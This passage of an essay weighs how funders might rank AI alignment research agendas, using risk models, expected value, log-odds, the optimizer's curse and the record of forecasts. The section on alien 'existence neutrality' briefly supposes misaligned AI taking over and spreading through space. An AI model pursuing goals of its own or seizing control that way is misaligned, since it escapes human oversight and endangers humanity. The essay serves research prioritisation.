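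- **Performance competitiveness:** could the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

Hubinger considers all four criteria necessary, so a proposal can't make up for failing one by doing very well on another. This is closer to multiplying probabilities, as in an expected value calculation, than to adding scores. But Hubinger assesses the proposals in prose, without probabilities, and notes that they aren't listed in order of importance.

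Many of the answers depend on facts that nobody knew in 2020. One proposal trains a model to imitate a person who can consult earlier versions of the model. Hubinger expected the model to be competitive at tasks that mainly require thinking but not at those that require fine motor control, so the proposal's value depends partly on which tasks matter most to the economy. Such facts could change how the proposals rank, even though they have little to do with how hard alignment is.

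Hubinger included only proposals that build advanced AI through machine learning. This excludes brain emulation, human enhancement, and efforts to find fundamentally different foundations for AI.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 overview covered the field largely one organisation at a time. It charted how difficult each group seemed to think alignment was and how much of the research each hoped to automate. The chart helps explain why the groups chose different work, but it doesn't show which was right.

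### Connecting the beliefs

A single probability that alignment is "hard" leaves out most of this detail. Each of the Shallow Review's 13 core problems may or may not be real, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, combinations. Nobody can estimate the value of agent theory separately for each one, so any estimate needs a model of how the problems depend on one another.

An early attempt, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), used fault trees, an engineering tool for tracing an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model also includes diagrams of the actions that might prevent a catastrophe. According to the paper, it could guide decisions even before anyone added numbers. For instance, if a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, making one of them perfect removes the reason to improve the other, but if either failure is enough,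 both need work.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, applied a similar idea to the wider debate about catastrophic risk from AI. It mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements, including how AI might reach human level, how fast it would improve after that and whether trained systems would develop goals of their own. It also linked each hypothesis to the others that depend on it. The team built software that could accept probabilities for these hypotheses, but doesn't appear to have published probabilities that a funder could use to rank research agendas.

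Filling in such a model would be difficult even for a single threat. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, focuses on the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control. It lists open questions about how to structure a model, combine evidence with expert judgement and check the results, but offers no complete model of any of these threats. People also need to know what the rival views are before they can average over them. A commenter on the 2023 Shallow Review complained that it is often unclear what the two sides disagree about, or whether they are discussing the same thing.

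### Choosing without probabilities

A funder could try to avoid the problem by looking for work that is useful in many situations, however likely each is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) does this for government-style crisis planning. It considers four kinds of danger: concentration of power, loss of control, AI combined with biological threats, and AI combined with cyber threats. For each kind, the planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations, which gives 32 scenarios in total. They then rate each capability a country might develop against every scenario and use a decision rule to turn the ratings into priorities.

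This protects planners from preparing only for the future they consider most likely. But the choice of scenarios partly determines how much weight each kind of future gets, as probabilities otherwise would, and the paper acknowledges that features outside the chosen three could introduce bias. If alignment is hard in half of the listed scenarios, an agenda that helps only in those will look useful half the time, even to someone who thinks they are very unlikely.

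The ranking depends on the decision rule as much as on the scenarios. In the original example, a funder who wants the best guaranteed result should choose agent theory, which removes at least 0.5 basis points, while the mainstream agenda might remove only 0.1. A funder who wants to limit the loss from choosing wrongly should choose the mainstream agenda, because choosing it by mistake forgoes 1.9 basis points, while choosing agent theory by mistake forgoes 9.5. Neither rule requires an estimate of the probability that alignment is hard.

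### Counting in log-odds

In 2022, Yudkowsky proposed another way to measure progress in a strategy he called "Death With Dignity". According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to him, Yudkowsky argues that alignment is so hard that humanity is very likely doomed, but that people should still maximise the log-odds of its survival by aiming for a dignified death. In a passage reproduced in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, he writes that humanity gains a little dignity if someone makes a heroic effort to warn the managers of an AGI project, even if they go ahead anyway.

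The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), where *s* is the probability of survival

An increase of one percentage point is worth much more on this scale when survival is unlikely:

| Probability of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
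| 1% to 2% | 0.0101 | 0.0204 | 0.703 |
| 50% to 51% | 1.0000 | 1.0408 | 0.040 |

The first gain is about 17.6 times the second, but the two have equal expected value because each raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point.

Measuring progress in log-odds may be good for morale. Someone who thinks survival has a 1% chance can see that doubling it is an achievement, even though the chance is still only 2%. Using log-odds doesn't change how a funder ranks agendas if they apply it to their overall estimate of survival, because the log-odds rise whenever that probability rises.

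Measuring gains in log-odds does change the ranking if the funder calculates the gain separately for the easy and hard cases and then averages. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival if alignment is easy and a 1% chance if it is hard. With the original numbers for the two agendas, agent theory then ranks first once the probability that alignment is hard exceeds about 36%, down from 83%. A funder who thinks the two cases are equally likely would choose agent theory, although it removes 1.25 basis points of risk on average and the mainstream agenda removes 5.05. This choice gives up 3.8 basis points of survival probability to improve the odds where they are worst, so averaging log-odds this way is the wrong method for anyone who wants the highest chance of survival.

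The reply to Yudkowsky accepts log-odds as the goal for the sake of argument but calls "dying with dignity" a depressing and demotivating way to pursue it. It recommends playing to one's outs, a phrase from card games that means planning around the cards that could still win. For example, a supporter of enhancement might plan around a long pause in AI development. A funder who reasons this way can avoid overstating the plan's value by accounting for how likely the pause is.

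### Which outcomes count

Everyone in the examples so far has wanted to prevent the same catastrophe, but people who agree on every probability may still rank agendas differently because they value different outcomes. A series of forum posts on the "Existence Neutrality Hypothesis" gives an extreme example. According to the hypothesis, little would be lost if humanity never settled space, because alien civilisations would eventually use most of the same resources, and use them about as well.

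The series guesses that aliens would recover 84% of the resources and create 90% as much value from each unit. Multiplying these gives about 75%, so humanity's failure to settle space would lose only a quarter of the value at stake. The series then estimates the marginal value of four aims, assuming a 50% chance that humanity aligns its AI:

| Aim | Value if aliens replace nothing | Value if aliens replace 75% |
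|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction from nuclear or biological weapons | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Make it less likely that misaligned AI settles space | 0 | 0.12 |
| Make it more likely that whoever settles space from Earth is aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Divide the effort between preventing extinction and improving alignment | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second aim goes from worthless to four times as valuable as preventing a nuclear or biological extinction. On this view, it would be better for a misaligned AI to destroy itself along with humanity than to take over and spread through space, because spreading would take resources that aliens might have used well.

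The series also speculates that some safety work could become harmful. Methods for controlling weak but misaligned AI might prevent it from killing everyone without making later systems more aligned. Dalrymple's proposed gatekeepers could have a similar effect, although the series doesn't assess formal methods or the other three long shots.

The guess about how well aliens would use the resources is extremely uncertain. The series gives an 80% range from a quarter to twice the value per unit that humanity would create. If aliens would create more than about 1.2 times as much value per unit, humanity's extinction would be an improvement by this calculation, because aliens who recovered 84% of the resources would create more value than humanity would have.

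One can reject that conclusion without settling the facts about aliens. The calculation assumes that total welfare across the universe is what matters and that almost all of it lies in the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would consider their deaths a disaster even if aliens later made good use of the galaxy.

That person might also be more sceptical of brain emulation and human enhancement. Both probably need a long halt in AI development, and many people alive now would die during a 40-year halt, some from diseases that aligned AI might have cured. For someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, those deaths would matter much less than even a slightly better chance that humanity survives.

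## Whether a research programme's chance of success can be estimated

People who agree on which outcomes matter still need to estimate each agenda's chance of technical success. They can't calculate it from past cases, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain or finished a theory of agency. Some researchers think rough odds are still better than none, since a funder who rejects an agenda has in effect treated its chances as low. Others think odds for unprecedented research contain almost no information, so a ranking based on them would mostly reflect errors in the estimates.

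### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks the chance of success can be estimated. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes his model for problems such as nuclear fusion or writing down a precise description of human values, where people don't know how much work a solution will take, even to within a factor of ten. The model treats each problem's difficulty as a fixed amount of total spending. Reaching that amount solves the whole problem, and spending less achieves nothing.

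Since nobody knows the difficulty, Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over doublings of spending. A solution is then as likely to cost between $100 million and $200 million as between $10 billion and $20 billion. If *x* is the lowest plausible cost and *y* the highest, then:

chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose people have spent $100 million on an agenda so far, and a solution might come at any total up to $100 billion. That thousandfold range contains about ten doublings, so each one carries a 10% chance of success. The next $10 million raises the total by a tenth and buys ln(1.1)/ln(1000), or about 1.4%. The same amount buys much less after a long run of failure:

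| Spent so far without success | Chance that the next $10 million succeeds |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.22% |
| $10 billion | 0.04% |

The upper limit on the problem's difficulty is the hardest number to guess, but it has surprisingly little effect on the estimate. The first $10 million would give a 4.1% chance of success with a limit of $1 billion, and 0.8% with a limit of $10 trillion. Raising the limit ten-thousandfold therefore lowers the odds only about fivefold. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, concludes that difficulty usually matters less than the size of the benefit and the amount other people already spend. This is probably the best argument for estimating rough odds, since an estimate can be useful even when its least certain input is wildly wrong.

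To turn the odds into a value, Cotton-Barratt treats an extra dollar as bringing the solution forward slightly. If *B* is the yearly benefit of having a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success before spending reaches *y*, then:

benefit per dollar = *p* × *B* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

For fusion, he guesses that success would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, that spending is $5 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. These guesses give $22 of benefit per dollar spent.

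The formula assumes that a solution is equally valuable whenever it arrives, but an alignment solution that arrives after dangerous AI may be worth nothing. If funding grows by 10% a year and dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, correcting this assumption roughly halves the benefit per dollar.

### What the even spread assumes

An even spread starting from today's total implies that success could come at any moment, which is clearly wrong for brain emulation. djbinder's lowest estimate for scanning a human brain is $4 billion, so the next $10 million can't complete an emulation. Cotton-Barratt discusses problems like this, where a task of unknown difficulty comes on top of a large, predictable one. The odds of success should then be zero until spending covers the predictable part, although early money may still bring success sooner.

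The even spread also assumes that the problem has a solution. One reader asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt answered that if a problem may be impossible, the funder should multiply the result by the probability that it can be solved. Failure should lower that probability too. If a funder initially believes an agenda has a 50% chance of being able to succeed at all, and $10 billion of the possible $100 billion produces nothing, that chance falls to 25%.

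This multiplication limits the model's usefulness for settling disputes about research that is unlikely to succeed. Critics of agent theory mostly doubt that any theorem would change how companies build AI, which has little to do with how much a theorem would cost to produce. If one funder gives a 50% chance that a useful theory exists and another gives 0.5%, their estimates differ a hundredfold, and the model's use of logarithms does not reduce that difference.

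### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a funder roughly estimates the chance of success for ten agendas and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options with the same true value. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. This overestimate shrinks when one option is better than the others, but more slowly than they first reported. According to their 2007 correction, if the true values are one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22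 because of a simulation error.

Estimates for research agendas can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, as Sempere's published figure for GovAI seems to have been. If ten equally good agendas have estimates with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 orders of magnitude too high, so the top-ranked agenda typically looks about 35 times as good as it is. The factor is about 7 with three agendas and about 110 with 30, so a funder who compares more agendas needs to be more sceptical of the top-ranked one.

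### Shrinking towards a prior

The usual correction is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have believed about the agenda before seeing the estimate. If both have normal distributions, the corrected estimate is an average weighted by precision:

weight on the estimate = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Take an agenda that looks 35 times as good as a typical one, with an error of one order of magnitude. The correction depends on how much the funder thinks agendas really differ. These results apply the formula to the logarithm of value:

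| Standard deviation of true values, in orders of magnitude | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value, as a multiple of a typical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 17 |

The corrected values are medians, so a funder who wants expected values also has to account for the small chance that an agenda is far better than its median.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, the correction lowers the top estimate but doesn't change the ranking. It can reverse the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If an agenda looks 100 times as good as a typical one, with an error of two orders of magnitude, its estimate shrinks to 2.5 times. If another looks only 10 times as good, with an error of half an order of magnitude, its estimate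 shrinks to 6.3 times and now ranks higher. Long shots generally have the least reliable estimates, so the correction tends to lower their estimates the most.

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticises donors who multiply several guesses together and give to whichever charity comes out highest. He compares them to someone who prefers a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. By that method, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

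Karnofsky gives an example in which the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action has value *X*, with an error that also has a standard deviation of *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so beyond a certain point, a larger claim on evidence this weak should lower a funder's estimate. He thinks this answers people who say that preventing extinction must be the best cause at any imaginable probability of success.

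That conclusion assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim and that the prior makes extreme values almost impossible. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped run the rival group Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that people should shrink their estimates, but argued that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong here. If a few projects are thousands of times as good as the rest, as Sempere's researchers believed, a funder should discount a very high estimate much less.

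Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky was objecting to careless calculation, and that a correctly calculated expected value already includes the prior. The two still differed in practice, because Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write the prior down. A funder could base the prior for agent theory on earlier work on agent theory, all AI safety research or all of pure mathematics, and would get a different answer each time. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior matters by working backwards from an estimate of $100 per life saved. If most similar charities differ by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260, but if they differ by a factor of 10,000, the figure is about $4,500.

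One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the options themselves. If the estimates vary by more than their errors would explain, the excess shows roughly how much the options really differ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a method of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. But four options, each unlikely to succeed, are too few to estimate a prior this way.

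Karnofsky prefers to rely on intuition, which he thinks draws on far more experience than anyone can put into a formula. That is reasonable for someone who has watched many charities succeed and fail, but less convincing for alignment. No funder has yet seen whether an alignment agenda prevented a catastrophe, so intuition has no record of outcomes to draw on either. GiveWell now takes an approach between intuition and formula. It says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting the main inputs sceptically, though not yet consistently.

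### Six energy programmes on one scale

Expert panels have estimated the odds of success for very different research programmes in other fields. *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005) describes a method the US National Research Council designed for the Department of Energy, which had to divide money among technologies as different as hybrid cars and carbon storage. Each panel has about six to eight people, none of them funded by the programme, and might include a manufacturer, an economist and a venture capitalist. Each member estimates probabilities in a questionnaire, discusses the combined answers, questions the department's staff again and then revises the numbers.

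The panel organises these probabilities in a decision tree. The first branch is whether the government funds the programme, the second is how well the research goes, and the third is whether the market accepts the result. The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation* illustrates this with invented numbers for efficient lighting, measured in lumens of light per watt of power:

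| Result achieved by US industry | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lumens per watt | 10% | 0% |
| 100 lumens per watt | 50% | 30% |
| No advance | 40% | 70% |

The expected benefit is $3,136 million with the programme and $2,323 million without it, after including the chance of progress abroad and the value of each combination of results. Only the difference of $813 million counts as the programme's expected benefit.

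Panels repeat the calculation for three futures: the government's official forecast, high oil and gas prices, and limits on carbon emissions. The guidance discourages them from assigning probabilities to these futures and averaging the results, so officials must decide how much weight to give each one. Carbon storage had value only if the government limited emissions, much as agent theory might have value mainly if alignment is hard.

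Six panels tried the method in 2005. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) concluded that the panels could apply it consistently, but warned the department not to allocate its budget according to the ratio of benefits to costs. The Council recommended that panels instead find the marginal value by redoing the tree with a different budget and seeing how much the expected benefit changes. It also reported that several panels thought their programme had very little chance of meeting its goals on time, though a later or smaller success could still be worth a lot.

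This shows that experts can put dissimilar programmes on a common scale, at least for economic benefits. It doesn't show that their odds were accurate, because the outcomes were still years away. Buildings' *National Academy of Sciences reports on the state of LED and OLED* describes a later review, which found that the switch to LEDs had been faster than expected and that the department's lighting programme had been a key part of it. But one success is little help in judging whether a panel should have put the chance at 10% or 50%.

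### How technology forecasts turned out

Energy costs provide a better test, since researchers can compare old forecasts with later prices. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts for six technologies against their actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from experts and from simple models that extend past trends, such as Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

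The models did better than the experts, whose ranges were generally too narrow and contained the actual cost much less often. Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that its tests covered only a few related technologies over at most ten years, so the models may not do better everywhere.

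Long-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021).

Forecasters seem to make the opposite mistake when they pick future breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had named as breakthroughs and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales. That standard is demanding, and some technologies may need more than the 10 to 15 years the study allowed. Still, the optimizer's curse predicts disappointment when editors choose the most exciting candidates from a long list, whereas the energy researchers were forecasting technologies that already had a market.

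A newer approach is to ask experts easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who had experts rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation needed customising. They then used data on older technologies with similar ratings to predict how fast costs would fall. In their tests on solar and wind power, the predicted ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

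### What alignment lacks

Energy forecasters have several advantages over evaluators of alignment research. They can use market prices to estimate what a cheaper light bulb is worth, while reductions in existential risk have no market price. They also have a long record of similar programmes. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky research, has funded more than 1,700 projects since 2009, which led to at least 173 companies. An evaluator can use those figures as a starting point for estimating the next project's chance of success. Alignment has had perhaps a few dozen agendas, and none has yet been tested on the superhuman systems it is meant for.

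The outputs of alignment research are also harder to measure. The lighting programme aimed for 150 lumens per watt by 2015, and the National Academies panel could ask what would happen if it received $25 million a year instead of the planned $50 million. An agent theorist can't easily say what fraction of a theory another $25 million would buy. Even if an agenda works, observers may never know whether a catastrophe would have happened without it.

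These difficulties affect some long shots more than others. Brain emulation has decades of data on the cost of mapping a neuron, which is the kind of trend that Meng and colleagues' models extend. Formal methods has counts of verified code and the hours needed to produce it. Germline engineering has genetic scores whose accuracy researchers can measure. Agent theory has nothing comparable, so its chance of technical success is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. None of the four has data on what would follow technical success, so even a funder with a reliable forecast of scanning costs wouldn't know whether an emulation would make AI safer.

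### Funders' forecasts about their own grants

Funders can at least test how well they predict smaller outcomes. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach probabilities to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 of these predictions, and staff had marked 743 of them as true or false.

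Open Philanthropy measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Its probabilities were mostly about right on average. Events that staff called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. But staff weren't very good at telling which events would happen. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them.

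GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) gives similar results for 198 forecasts. Unlikely events happened somewhat more often than GiveWell predicted, and likely events somewhat less often. For example, events given an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long work would take, which is a bad sign for agendas that have to finish before dangerous AI arrives.

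Both records are mildly encouraging about rough odds, since most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts took seconds or minutes and still did better than chance. But the same people usually made and scored the forecasts, and many concerned hiring, renewals or other routine milestones. A grantmaker who can predict whether a theorist will publish a paper may not be able to predict whether the paper will matter. About half the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Prieto gives no separate score for AI safety.

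Longer forecasts might fill this gap, but few old ones are good enough to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to judge, while for others it was hard to find out what had happened. Alignment funders could avoid vagueness by forecasting specific intermediate results, such as whether a company will use a method from agent theory to evaluate a model by 2030. In ten years they would know whose odds to trust, though by some AI timelines that would be too late.

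### When proofs become cheap

AI systems have become much better at mathematics since 2025, and most published judgements of the theory-heavy agendas predate this improvement. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, and O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated formal methods and agent theory between December 2024 and March 2025. Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough idea of how out of date these judgements could be.

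In the earlier example, the first $10 million bought a 1.4% chance of success. If AI makes all of the research ten times cheaper, $10 million buys work that used to cost $100 million. That doubles the total amount of work, so the chance rises to 10%. But any parts of the research that AI doesn't make cheaper limit this gain. If proofs account for half the cost and AI makes them free, while the other half costs the same as before, $10 million buys only $20 million worth of the old work, and the chance rises to 2.6%.

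The slow part of formal methods research is probably writing the specification. AI has already reduced the work of verifying software, as Ammann's figures show, so a low estimate from 2024 needs revising if it was based on the work proofs required, but may not if it was based on the difficulty of describing the real world accurately. For agent theory, the slow part is more likely to be finding the right definitions and getting developers to use the results. Dewey's main doubt in 2017 was whether MIRI's theory would apply to real AI systems, and producing proofs faster doesn't resolve that doubt.

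When proofs are easy to produce, a grant can also become less valuable, because AI companies may soon prove the same theorems for their own reasons. ARIA concluded this about its cancelled machine-learning award.
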